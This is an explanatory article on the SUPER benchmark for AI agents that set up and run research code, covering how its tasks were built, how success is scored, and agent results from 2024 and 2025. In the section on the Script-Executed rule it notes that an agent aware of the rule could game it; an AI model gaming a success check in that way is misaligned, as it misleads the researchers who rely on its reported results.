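# SUPER: the Allen Institute for AI's benchmark for setting up and running research code

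## What SUPER asks of an agent and how its problems were made

SUPER is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule) for AI agents that run other people's research code. The name is short for "Setting UP and Executing tasks from Research repositories". Eight researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in September 2024. In *SUPER*, Bogin, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported that the best agent they tried scored 16.3% on the benchmark's 45 complete tasks.

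An agent here is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. A research repository is the folder of code that accompanies a published paper, usually on the code-sharing website GitHub. Nearly all of this code relies on outside software packages, called dependencies, and often on particular versions of them. The packages keep changing after the paper comes out while the repository mostly doesn't, so a script that ran in 2021 may stop with an error in 2024.

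Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, measured how common this is. A Jupyter notebook is a document that mixes text and results with blocks of runnable code, called cells. They tried to automatically rerun 15,817 Python notebooks that had their dependencies listed in standard files. The listed packages installed for 10,388 notebooks. Of those, 1,203 (about 12%) ran to the end without an error, and 879 of them reproduced the originally recorded results. Nobody fixed errors by hand, and a patient programmer could presumably have gotten many more to run.

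Besides package problems, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, list missing datasets, file paths that exist only on the author's machine and code that needs a login to an outside service. When they rebuilt the software environment for 443 of the notebooks, inferring unlisted packages from the code, they fixed two thirds of the earlier dependency failures, yet 53.7% of the notebooks still reproduced their original outputs poorly. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) found that, among the code packages that accompany software-engineering papers, 78.8% ran when none of three environment problems was present and 8% when all three were. Machine-learning research code still has such problems. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) got usable outcomes at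 the first attempt for 13 of 39 test cases from research repositories, and for 24 after limited repairs.

People find the job slow too. In *NLP Reproducibility For All*, Storks, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for papers in natural language processing (NLP, the part of AI that deals with text) whose results they could reproduce on one graphics processor with reasonable effort, and managed 3 out of 24. They then gave each of 93 students one of the three to reproduce. Set-up took the research team about two hours per paper, and the students between under an hour and nearly 30 hours. Differences in skill explained at most 18.5% of that spread. The students complained most often about poorly specified dependencies. The preprint of *SUPER* cites this study as showing that set-up is the hardest part of reproducing an experiment. That slightly overstates the finding, because the students also counted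 preparing the data and training the model among the hardest steps.

### One task, step by step

In an example task from Bogin and colleagues, the agent must train a model with a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) and measure the model's performance on a dataset the user supplies. The agent works in a notebook that accepts both Python code and system commands and keeps its state from one cell to the next.

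The agent begins by copying (cloning) the repository onto the test machine and installing the packages it needs. Then it downloads the user's data. The repository's code wasn't written for this dataset, so the agent has to find where the code loads data and change it to suit the new file. When the agent starts the training script, it crashes because the repository needs a particular version of a package but doesn't specify which. The agent has to work this out from the error message, install a compatible version and try again. When training finishes, the agent reads off the requested metrics and submits them in a prescribed format.

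In one SUPER task, the user wants to know how accurately gpt2-small, a small language model from 2019, classifies sentences in a private dataset on Google Drive using the method in an AI21 Labs repository. The instructions specify the number of runs and define label 0 as negative and label 1 as positive, but give no hint about which packages to install or which file to edit.

### What earlier benchmarks left out

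Benchmarks before SUPER already tested agents on running and repairing code. In SWE-bench, agents resolve reported issues in well-known Python projects. In MLAgentBench, they improve a machine-learning experiment contained in a single script. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) describes DS-1000 as a set of data-science questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, each with a code snippet to complete. ML-Bench is the closest to SUPER because its agent version requires the agent to set up a repository and run something in it, but its scoring does not check whether the resulting numbers are right.

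The preprint of *SUPER* compares the five as follows.

| Benchmark | Agent must set up the repository | Scoring checks the outcome | Source repositories | Median GitHub stars | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPER (complete tasks) | yes | yes | 45 | 14 | 45 |
| ML-Bench (agent version) | yes | no | 18 | 9,632 | 9,641 |
| SWE-bench | no | yes | 12 | 12,557 | 2,300 |
| MLAgentBench | no | yes | not given | not given | 15 |
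| DS-1000 | no | yes | 8 | 35,309 | 1,000 |

SUPER combined required set-up with outcome checking, neither of which was new by itself, and did so on mostly little-known code. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, and Bogin and colleagues use them as a rough proxy for how well documented and ready to run a repository is likely to be. The median repository has 14 stars, and 20 of the 45 have fewer than ten. Five have more than 1,000 each, led by Stanford's search system ColBERT with 2,826, and those five hold over three quarters of all the stars in the set.

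### The Expert set

The 45 complete tasks, which the researchers wrote by hand, make up the Expert set. The repositories come from Papers With Code, a public database that links papers to their code, and the researchers used only text-based research and repositories from 2021 onwards. Each task requires running a single experiment that the repository's readme file (its introductory instructions) or one of its scripts already covers. Where they could, the researchers made the task harder by substituting a dataset or model that isn't in the documentation. Depending on the substitution, the agent may need to change one line in a configuration file or write a new data reader.

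Every task also had to run on an ordinary processor (CPU), without the graphics processors (GPUs) that most machine-learning code is written for, and within ten minutes of computing time. This is why the tasks use small models and include instructions to load only the first ten examples of a dataset or to train for one epoch, a single pass through the data. The *SUPER* preprint argues that these limits make nothing easier for the agent. This is mostly right, because code written for a GPU needs changes before it will run on a CPU, and an agent can't cut a dataset down to ten rows until it has found the line that loads it. But short runs spare agents some of the problems of real experiments, such as a job that crashes on its second day.

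The limits also affect what counts as a correct answer. A model trained on ten examples for one epoch produces numbers of no scientific interest, and they will not match those in the original paper. The agent's target is the gold answer, which is what the expert's solution printed under the same restrictions. A high score on SUPER is therefore evidence that an agent can get a specified experiment running correctly. The benchmark doesn't test whether the paper's published findings hold up.

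The team hired freelancers on Upwork to write the solutions, at $30 to $40 an hour, after trying them out on a pilot task. These experts worked in Google Colab, an online notebook service, and submitted their notebook, their answers, the exact version of the repository and the version of every package they had installed. They also had to report each decision the task had left open, such as a training setting with no default value. The team added these decisions to the task description so that any two agents that did the task correctly should get the same number. The team then reran each solution several times and required the results to agree to within 0.01.

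The researchers dropped tasks whose solutions required changing the installed version of Python, because their test environment didn't allow it. They also dropped a few whose experiments the experts themselves could not get to run in Colab. This makes the benchmark fairer, since every remaining task has a known solution, but it also excludes some of the hardest set-up problems.

Bogin and colleagues put the total cost at $6,580 for 50 solutions, of which they kept 45. That comes to $131.60 per solution, or about 3.3 hours of work at $40 an hour and 4.4 hours at $30. These hours are inferred from the total cost, since nobody timed the experts for this purpose, and they are too high if the total also covers platform fees or failed attempts. The estimate is consistent with the experts' rules, which allowed four hours per task and up to two more on approval.

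The finished solutions average 44.3 lines of code across 14.4 notebook cells. That is little code for an afternoon's work, and presumably most of the time goes into working out what to write. The count also slightly understates the work, because experts could read files in a browser or editor, which the notebook didn't record, and could leave out cells with failed attempts. An agent has to do all its reading through explicit commands.

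### The Masked set

When an agent fails a complete task, its wrong answer reveals little about how far it got, since it could have failed at the first package or at the last line. To measure progress in more detail, the researchers cut the 45 expert solutions into 152 smaller problems, the Masked set, using a method they call code masking. The method is loosely based on cloze tests, language exercises in which pupils fill in missing words.

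The researchers take an expert's notebook and remove the cells that deal with one aspect of the job. They run the cells that don't depend on the missing ones, then give the agent this half-finished session and a note on what remains to be done. For example, if the missing cells made GPU code run on a CPU, the agent finds the earlier steps already done and is told to make whatever changes the CPU requires and get the script `train.py` to run. The researchers chose goals like this because success is easy to recognize. When `train.py` completes, it prints its metrics.

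The problems fall into seven categories. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Category | Share | Problems | Average lines in expert solution | What a typical solution does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 38 | 6.5 | run the evaluation script, then load its output file and report the metrics |
| Data | 23.7% | 36 | 22.7 | download a custom dataset and adapt the code that loads it |
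| Dependencies | 19.7% | 30 | 4.1 | install an older version of a package |
| Configuration | 12.5% | 19 | 8.2 | edit scripts to set the details of the experiment |
| Issue | 9.2% | 14 | 5.8 | fix a runtime error, such as data arrays of incompatible shapes |
| CPU | 7.2% | 11 | 5.1 | remove the commands that send work to a GPU |
| Other | 2.6% | 4 | 3.8 | save the trained model so that evaluation can load it |

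Version conflicts, the most common complaint about old research code, account for only a fifth of these problems, and experts fix them in about four lines. Data problems take more than five times as much code. A masked problem is easier than a full task both because it is smaller and because a human expert has already done the steps before it correctly, so the agent doesn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

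### The Auto set

Forty-five tasks are too few to train an agent on, and at over $130 each, hundreds would have been too expensive to commission. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, write a larger batch called the Auto set, which they intended for developing agents rather than evaluating them.

They started with 5,915 text-related repositories from Papers With Code and removed those that they couldn't copy, that had no readme file, or that depended on paid access to commercial language models. GPT-4o then answered four questions about each of the rest: whether the code works with one of a list of common datasets, whether it can run on a CPU, whether it supports one of a list of common model families, and whether the readme file gives an example command for starting an experiment. Only repositories with four yeses went through, which left 1,006.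 From each readme file GPT-4o wrote one task, or declined to. After the researchers dropped the refusals and the tasks that named a script they couldn't find or use, 604 remained, each from a different repository. (The abstract in the publisher's online archive gives 602, but the body of the same paper and the preprint both say 604.)

Auto tasks are simpler than Expert tasks. In one, the agent must run a prompt-selection method on SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews, using a small model called opt-125m. The task specifies which script to run. In the version that Bragg and colleagues print, the agent may make arbitrary assumptions about any missing detail, whereas the Expert tasks were meant to leave no details open. The work is mostly installing dependencies and getting the experiment started, though some Auto tasks require things the Expert set excludes, such as switching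 to another version of Python.

Nobody solved these tasks in advance, and some can't be solved. The researchers checked a random 100 and judged 81 feasible. Most of the others had dead links or missing code, and a few made no sense, such as using a model that only classifies text to generate it. If the sample is representative, around 115 of the 604 tasks are impossible, and even a perfect agent would score at most roughly 80%.

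### How SUPER counts success

For the Expert and Masked sets the main measure is accuracy. Most tasks request one or a few values, usually metrics, and a value counts as correct if it matches the gold answer to within 0.01. A task's score is the fraction of its values that are correct, and the accuracy of an agent is the average over tasks:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{v_i}$$

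Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $v_i$ the number of values that task $i$ requests and $c_i$ the number the agent got right. Because only the result counts, an agent can use a different method from the expert's. The tiny datasets weaken the check somewhat. With ten test examples, accuracy can take only eleven values, so a wrongly configured run will occasionally produce the right one by chance.

The landmark score gives credit for progress. For each solution, the researchers picked two to six pieces of printed output, three on average, that show a step has happened, such as a message that the data has loaded or that training is complete. The score is the share of these that appear anywhere in the agent's outputs. It is lenient because a training run with the wrong settings prints the same closing message as a correct one. In rare cases it can be too harsh, when an agent reaches the right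 answer by an unusual route without printing the expected messages.

An agent's accuracy and landmark score can differ on the same task, as an invented example shows. Suppose a task requires two metrics for a classifier on a test set of ten sentences, its accuracy and its F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses). The gold answers are 0.70 and 0.82, and the expected landmarks are messages for data loaded, training completed and evaluation finished. An agent loads the data and trains the model correctly, but skips the repository's evaluation script and writes its own code, which computes F1 separately for positive and negative sentences and averages the two. It reports 0.70 and 0.41. Only the first value is right, so the agent's accuracy on the task is 50%. Its landmark score is 67%, because only the evaluation message is missing.

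The Auto set has no gold answers, so neither accuracy nor the landmark score can be measured. Bogin and colleagues instead use a rule of thumb called Script-Executed, which requires the script named in the task to run for at least ten seconds without raising an error. The ten-second minimum screens out scripts that quit at once, for example because of a missing argument. To test the rule, they applied it to one agent's attempts at the Masked set, where the other measures were available. It agreed with the landmark score in 90% of cases (counting a landmark score above one half as a success) but with accuracy in only 69%. Some scripts produced the right answer and then crashed while drawing a figure, while others ran long enough to pass and failed later. They concede that an agent aware of the rule could game it.

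More generally, research code often runs without error even when the experiment is wrong, so Script-Executed is best read as a measure of set-up alone. Shulepov made small changes to experiments in machine-learning repositories, such as altering a random seed, a package version or the way the data was divided, then ran the repositories' existing checks. The checks caught 2 of 23 real changes.

Bogin and colleagues describe their best agent as "solving" 16.3% of the Expert set, but this figure is an average over three runs that includes partial credit. Within each run, a half-right answer like the invented one above earns half a point. One full task is worth 2.2 percentage points, and the paper lists one weak agent at 1.1%, a score that is only possible with partial credit. Since partial credit can only raise the average, the best agent solved at most 16.3% of the tasks outright on average,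 or about seven of the 45 per run.

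## What the 2024 experiments found

Bogin and colleagues tested agents built on four language models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. The last two are open models, which anyone can download and run. Bragg and colleagues have since tested newer models on the same 45 complete tasks.

Each agent worked in an isolated notebook with 30 minutes to run commands, not counting the time the model took to reply. If a command ran for more than five minutes, the agent could interrupt it or keep waiting. The model could read up to 600,000 tokens (pieces of text, on average slightly shorter than an English word) for a complete task or an Auto task, and 400,000 for a masked sub-problem. An agent that hit a limit before submitting an answer scored zero for accuracy but kept its credit for landmarks. The expert solutions scored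 perfectly in this environment three times in a row, so the tasks were solvable as set up.

Agents can use up the token limit quickly because the software resends the history of the model's work at every step, and all of it counts toward the limit. At an average of 15,000 tokens per step, 600,000 tokens last 40 steps, and the output of a single installation or training script can be 10,000 to 40,000 tokens long. The team therefore showed the model up to 50,000 characters of the latest output but only the last 500 characters of each earlier one. An agent that read a long readme file at its second step had lost nearly all of it by the fourth, except for what it had put in its own notes.

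### Three scaffolds

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. The simplest of the three scaffolds in these experiments was ReAct, in which the model writes a short thought, chooses an action, sees the result and repeats. Yao, Zhao and colleagues first tried it on encyclopedia questions and text-based games in *ReAct* (2022). In SUPER, the model could either run a notebook cell or submit its final answer. Since a cell can contain any Python code or system command, these two actions are in principle enough to do everything a task requires.

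The agents struggled to edit files this way and usually fell back on `sed`, a command-line tool best suited to changing single lines. Bogin and colleagues therefore built ReAct-SUPER, which adds an edit command. The agent supplies the file's name, the exact lines to replace and the new lines. If the old lines match except for the spaces around them, which matter in Python, the command suggests the correct version. If they occur in several places, it shows the first two and prompts the agent for more surrounding lines. Commands based on line numbers worked less well in early trials.

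*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed to fix the reported issues in SWE-bench. It uses line numbers and follows the same loop as ReAct, but has more tools, including a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, commands for searching files, and an edit command that rejects changes with syntax errors. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, Yang's team found that it solved 18.0% of tasks with the edit command and 10.3% without it. For SUPER, Bogin's team rewrote SWE-Agent's instructions to suit research tasks and gave all three scaffolds the same worked examples.

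### The scores

All scores are percentages. The Expert figures for GPT-4o are averages over three runs. A dash means the team published no score.

| Scaffold | Model | Expert accuracy | Expert landmarks | Masked accuracy | Masked landmarks | Auto (Script-Executed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 36.8 | 46.1 | 74.9 | 18.0 |
| ReAct-SUPER | GPT-4o | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.6 | 72.5 | 18.8 |
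| ReAct | GPT-4o | 12.2 | 33.6 | 37.0 | 65.7 | 14.0 |
| SWE-Agent | GPT-4o mini | 3.3 | 16.1 | 27.0 | 51.8 | 5.2 |
| ReAct-SUPER | GPT-4o mini | 5.6 | 20.6 | 31.5 | 58.3 | 14.8 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o mini | – | – | – | – | 16.0 |
| SWE-Agent | Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6 | 4.8 | 17.4 | 35.0 | – |
| ReAct-SUPER | Llama 3.1 70B | 6.1 | 9.6 | 22.8 | 38.3 | – |
| SWE-Agent | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 26.6 | – |
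| ReAct-SUPER | Mixtral 8x22B | 3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 13.2 | – |

Most attempts at complete tasks failed early. A task has three landmarks on average, so the best agent, with a landmark score of 36.8%, typically reached about one. On the masked sub-problems, it reached three quarters of the landmarks but gave the right answer less than half the time. So agents often got code running and then reported a wrong number or none. Bogin and colleagues take the landmark scores as a sign that agents could already help with set-up. They also warn that researchers might draw conclusions from an agent's faulty work without checking it, which seems most likely when a run has finished normally.

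The open models scored at most 6.1% on complete tasks, and some of that may come from guessing. With SWE-Agent, Mixtral earned credit equivalent to half a task without reaching any landmarks, and Llama's accuracy was higher than its landmark score. A correct run should almost always print the messages that count as landmarks, so lucky guesses are the most likely explanation.

Bogin and colleagues report that SWE-Agent beat ReAct-SUPER with GPT-4o but did slightly worse with "all weaker models", and suggest that the weaker models made poorer use of SWE-Agent's extra tools. This comparison holds for the complete tasks, but on the masked sub-problems Mixtral scored higher with SWE-Agent (9.5%) than with ReAct-SUPER (7.0%).

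The team tested agents on 250 of the 604 tasks in the Auto set. The best agent got the named script to run in 18.8% of them, which is surprisingly low given that these tasks are simpler and the measure is more lenient. Part of the reason is that around a fifth of the Auto tasks are impossible. If no agent passed any of those, the best score on the rest would be about 23%. No one had checked that the rest could run in the test environment, either.

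The reliability of these Auto scores depends on Script-Executed. On ReAct-SUPER's attempts at the Masked set, this metric agreed with the landmark score 90% of the time but with accuracy only 69% of the time. Even 69% is weaker agreement than it seems, because ReAct-SUPER with GPT-4o had an accuracy of 41.6% there, so a rule that called every attempt a failure would have agreed with accuracy about 58% of the time. The Auto scores also don't rank agents very reliably. GPT-4o mini with plain ReAct scored 16.0%, above the larger GPT-4o with the same scaffold.

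### How much 45 tasks can settle

Bogin and colleagues report a best Expert score of 16.3 ± 2.1%. The ±2.1, equal to about one task, is the variation between three runs on the same tasks. It does not include the larger uncertainty from the choice of repositories, since a different set of 45 would have produced a different score.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

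$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.163 \times 0.837}{45}} \approx 0.055$$

The 95% confidence interval for the best agent's underlying success rate is roughly 5% to 27%, which is about 11 percentage points (1.96 standard errors) on each side of the measured rate.

The all-or-nothing assumption makes this interval a little too wide, because partial credit reduces the spread of scores. Averaging over three runs narrows it further. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed with simulated data that the formula tends to understate uncertainty on small benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, gives roughly 8% to 30% here.

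*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) directly measured how much scores vary with the choice of tasks on a similar benchmark, SWE-bench Verified (a checked version of SWE-bench with 500 tasks). Qiu repeatedly drew 40 random tasks and recalculated the scores of agents that had attempted all 500. The standard deviation was about 7 points, somewhat more than the 5.5 calculated for SUPER. This is expected because scores near 50% vary more than scores near 16%.

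These results establish that the agents of 2024 failed at most complete tasks, but they aren't enough to rank the three scaffolds. With GPT-4o, SWE-Agent beat ReAct-SUPER by 1.9 points, less than one task, and plain ReAct by 4.1 points, less than two tasks. The landmark scores put ReAct-SUPER first. A task-by-task comparison, which Miller recommends, would be more precise than comparing averages because all three scaffolds faced the same tasks. But under the same all-or-nothing assumption, even a correlation of 0.9 between the results of SWE-Agent and ReAct would leave a margin of ±4.7 points on their 4.1-point difference.

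The Masked set has more problems, and a simple calculation gives a margin of ±8 points on its best score. However, its 152 problems come from only 45 tasks, and an agent that copes with one part of a repository may well cope with the others. The standard correction, which Qiu tested on real benchmark results, multiplies the margin by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of problems per source (here about 3.4) and $\rho$ measures how alike the results from one source are. Nobody has published $\rho$ for SUPER. For SWE-bench tasks from the same project Qiu estimated about 0.04, which would barely change the margin. For variants of the same school mathematics problem the estimate was 0.74, which would raise it to about ±13. GPT-4o's lead over the open models is large enough to survive either correction. SWE-Agent's nine-point lead over plain ReAct may not be.

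Bogin and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's size could affect statistical significance, but they argue that other respected benchmarks are small too, such as HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems. They also point to earlier research suggesting that a large benchmark can be cut to 100 examples and still be useful. They add that a small set is cheaper to run, which matters when agents produce long outputs, and that developers can tune their agents on the Auto set without overfitting to the test tasks. The cost argument is reasonable, but the comparisons are less convincing because every benchmark they list has at least 100 problems, more than twice as many as the Expert set.

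### Why complete tasks were so much harder than their parts

SWE-Agent with GPT-4o scored 46.1% on sub-problems and 16.3% on complete tasks. A drop of this kind is to be expected if a complete task requires getting every part right. There are about 3.4 sub-problems per task, so if success on one part had no bearing on success on another, the expected rate for complete tasks would be

$$0.461^{152/45} \approx 0.073$$

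or about 7%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same kind of multiplication to explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks.

The actual score is more than twice as high, although with only 45 tasks the difference is close to the margin of error. It is higher even though the agent has two disadvantages on a complete task that the formula does not account for. The agent's earlier mistakes affect its later steps, and it gets only 600,000 tokens, compared with a total of about 1.35 million for the sub-problems of an average task.

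One reason the score can still exceed 7% is that some repositories are easier than others. Suppose an agent solves 70% of the parts in half of the tasks and 22% in the other half, which still averages 46%. It would then complete about 30% of the easy tasks and under 1% of the hard ones, or 15% overall. Ord describes this effect in a footnote. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimates the overall success rate whenever success on one step tends to go with success on others.

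Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap with much newer models in *APIFlow-Bench*. Their agents carried out chains of up to 20 dependent operations on simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of the individual operations. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-operation chains, but it completed 72.7%. They suggest that this is partly because an agent that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest, and partly because their scoring checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. SUPER's accuracy measure similarly lets an agent skip or botch a step without losing credit if the final number is right.

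Scores from a collection of tasks, such as SUPER's, can't show whether agents become more reliable once they are past the first few steps. Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's failure rate stays constant through a task, and decided in 2026 that it probably falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern as a falling failure rate, even if the rate within each task never changes.

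### Where the agents went wrong

Each masked sub-problem concerns one aspect of the work, so Bogin and colleagues could compare accuracy by type of problem. They don't name the agent behind these figures, but the overall average implied by the figures is consistent with SWE-Agent using GPT-4o and too high for either ReAct scaffold without retries.

| Category | Accuracy | Average lines in expert solution |
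|---|---|---|
| CPU (making GPU code run on an ordinary processor) | 73% | 5.1 |
| Issue (fixing a runtime error) | 61% | 5.8 |
| Dependencies | 54% | 4.1 |
| Goal (running the experiment and reporting the result) | 43% | 6.5 |
| Configuration | 38% | 8.2 |
| Data | 27% | 22.7 |

The SUPER paper's explanation is that agents do better when an error message identifies the problem. Code that expects a GPU stops with an error if there isn't one, and an incompatible package usually produces an error that includes its name. When an agent has to make a repository load an unfamiliar dataset, there is no comparable error, so it has to read the code and work out where the change belongs.

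The agents' working records show that they often guessed how to call the relevant code without reading it. For instance, they would add `n_examples=10` to a command to limit the data to ten examples, although the script had no such option. In other cases the script did have a suitable option, but the agent missed it and tried unsuccessfully to rewrite the code instead. Once an agent chose an approach, it kept to it until something failed. The trimmed history may have contributed, since an agent that did read a file could soon no longer see most of it.

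The length of the solutions could also explain much of the pattern. The three categories with the lowest accuracy are also the three in which experts wrote the most code, and data problems had both the lowest accuracy and the most code. The most useful comparison is between goal and issue problems, because their solutions are nearly the same length. The agent did 18 points better on issue problems, but there were only 14 of them, so the difference could be chance. When the categories are pooled, the agent scored about 60% on the 55 CPU, issue and dependency problems and 36% on the 93 others. That gap is unlikely to be chance, but it could be due to missing error messages, longer solutions or both.

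Adding the edit command to ReAct helped a little. With GPT-4o on the Masked set, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.6% and the landmark score from 65.7% to 72.5%. The accuracy gain is about seven problems out of 152 in a single run, so it is only suggestive. It is also smaller than the gain Yang and colleagues got from their edit command on SWE-bench, which makes sense because every SWE-bench task requires changing code, while many SUPER problems need only a different package or the right command.

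The team also tested Reflexion, a method for letting agents learn from failure. When ReAct-SUPER ended an attempt without submitting an answer, the model reviewed what it had done and wrote a new plan, then started again with that plan in its instructions. It had three attempts, each with a third of the usual token budget. Accuracy on the Masked set rose from 41.6% to 45.4%, a gain of about six problems. Bogin and colleagues call the effect minimal and suggest that retrying is unlikely to help a model that lacks the ability to solve a problem. The experiment was a narrow test of that idea, because an agent that submitted a wrong answer never got another attempt.

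## How later models did on the same 45 tasks

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 41.1% on the 45 complete tasks in a plain ReAct loop, two and a half times the best score of 2024. By comparison, the edit command and the retries that Bogin and colleagues tried in 2024 each added a few points. In two other scaffolds, though, GPT-5 did no better than the 2024 agents.

These results come from AstaBench, a suite of 11 benchmarks for research agents that the Allen Institute for AI launched in August 2025. Bragg and colleagues published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, and the science chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers it.

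### How AstaBench uses SUPER

AstaBench has more than 2,400 problems in four areas: understanding scientific literature, writing and running code, analyzing data, and carrying out whole research projects. SUPER's 45 complete tasks form one of its three coding benchmarks, called SUPER-Expert. Developers can practice on 50 of the Auto tasks, but these are a rough guide at best because they have no gold answers. AstaBench doesn't include the Masked set.

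The agent works in a notebook, as in 2024, but the notebook is now a standard tool that any agent can call. The public leaderboard marks agents that use their own tools instead. The software also logs how much text each model reads and writes. Bragg and colleagues convert this usage into dollars with a frozen price list, including the discounts providers give for text they have already processed. When they update the list, they recalculate every earlier cost, so a price cut doesn't make a newer agent look cheaper than an older one.

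The scores imply that a half-right answer still earns partial credit, although the scoring is described as an exact match with the expert's answer. If each task were worth one point or nothing, the score from a single run would be a whole number of forty-fifths, such as 33.3% (15 tasks) or 35.6% (16 tasks), but GPT-5 mini scored 34.6%. An average over several runs could also produce that score, but the agents apparently ran only once, because every published score on CORE-Bench-Hard, a set of 37 problems in the same suite, is a whole number of thirty-sevenths. With partial credit, GPT-5's 41.1% is worth 18.5 tasks, so it fully solved at most 18.

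An agent's overall AstaBench score is a poor guide to its SUPER score, which counts for only a twelfth of the total. The institute's own agent, Asta v0, passes each problem to a specialized helper agent. It had the suite's highest overall score, 53.0%, but scored 19.4 ± 10.4% on SUPER's tasks.

### The 2025 scores

The table gives accuracy in percent with 95% confidence intervals, followed by the average cost per task. A dash marks a combination with no published score.

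| Model | ReAct | Smolagents Coder | Asta Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.1 ± 12.9 ($0.59) | 3.6 ± 4.8 ($0.08) | 13.5 ± 9.4 ($0.37) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.6 ± 13.2 ($0.11) | 14.2 ± 8.9 ($0.24) | 12.8 ± 9.1 ($0.07) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.6 ± 11.1 ($0.45) | 11.7 ± 8.0 ($3.56) | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0 ± 10.7 ($0.88) | 7.5 ± 6.0 ($0.80) | – |
| o3 | 16.3 ± 9.6 ($0.37) | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.1 ± 8.3 ($0.08) | 16.8 ± 9.6 ($0.81) | – |
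| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 ± 7.5 ($0.16) | 7.0 ± 6.9 ($0.15) | 16.3 ± 9.4 ($0.29) |
| GPT-4o | 5.9 ± 6.7 ($0.32) | 3.9 ± 4.9 ($1.35) | 5.6 ± 6.4 ($0.46) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.7 ± 5.2 ($0.18) | 8.1 ± 7.0 ($0.32) | – |

These intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the set, unlike the ±2.1 points from repeated runs in 2024. The formula fails for the lowest scores, since 3.6 ± 4.8 would include success rates below zero. A Wilson interval for that score runs from about 1% to 14%.

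If two agents' results are independent, the margin on the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For GPT-5 and o3 in ReAct this gives

$$\sqrt{12.9^2 + 9.6^2} \approx 16.1$$

Their scores differ by 24.8 points, which is hard to put down to chance. GPT-5's 18.5-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 barely exceeds the margin of error of 17.0 points. GPT-5's 6.5-point lead over GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 mini's 12-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance. A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow these margins of error somewhat.

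The ReAct column is the best evidence that the models themselves improved, because the tasks and the scaffold are the same in every row. GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, scored 5.9%. GPT-4.1 and o3, both from April 2025, scored 11.2% and 16.3%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 41.1%. Most of the gain came with GPT-5. General improvement doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-5 beat o3 by five points or less on most of AstaBench's benchmarks, and SUPER was one of four where the gap was much larger.

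These figures are from 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so 41.1% is not the limit of what current models can do. The AstaBench leaderboard still accepts new submissions. GPT-5 might also have done better with other settings. Bragg and colleagues report in their launch post that they left the general-purpose agents at "medium" reasoning effort, the default for how much a model deliberates before it acts.

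### What an attempt costs

An average attempt by GPT-5 in ReAct cost $0.59, so running all 45 tasks cost about $27 in model fees. Bogin's team had paid $131.60 for each expert solution. The prices aren't directly comparable, because all the expert solutions work while fewer than half of GPT-5's do, and a user without the gold answers can't tell which. GPT-5 cost about $1.43 for each task's worth of credit it earned (cost divided by accuracy), compared with $0.30 for GPT-5 mini, which made the smaller model better value for someone who can easily check the results.

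Price per token is a poor predictor of these costs. Gemini 2.5 Flash is much cheaper per token than Claude Sonnet 4, yet it cost about twice as much per task in ReAct. Bragg and colleagues explain that weaker models often take more steps or get stuck in loops. The scaffold also matters. Claude Sonnet 4 cost eight times as much in Smolagents Coder as in ReAct and scored about half as high.

### One model, three scaffolds

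AstaBench's version of ReAct is deliberately minimal, with no instructions tailored to SUPER. The model issues commands in its native tool-call format, the structured format its developer designed for calling tools. Smolagents Coder, the reference agent of the open-source smolagents library, has the model write a block of Python for every action, with the tools available as functions. This is more flexible in principle, because one block can loop over many files or pass one tool's output to another. Asta Code is the 2024 ReAct-SUPER agent rebuilt for AstaBench, including its command for editing files.

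GPT-5 scored 37.5 points lower in Smolagents Coder than in ReAct, and 27.6 points lower in Asta Code than in ReAct. Both gaps exceed their margins of 13.8 and 16.0 points. GPT-5 mini scored about 20 points lower in each than in ReAct. The gap between ReAct and Smolagents Coder was smaller for the six other models with scores in both, and two of the six did slightly better in Smolagents Coder.

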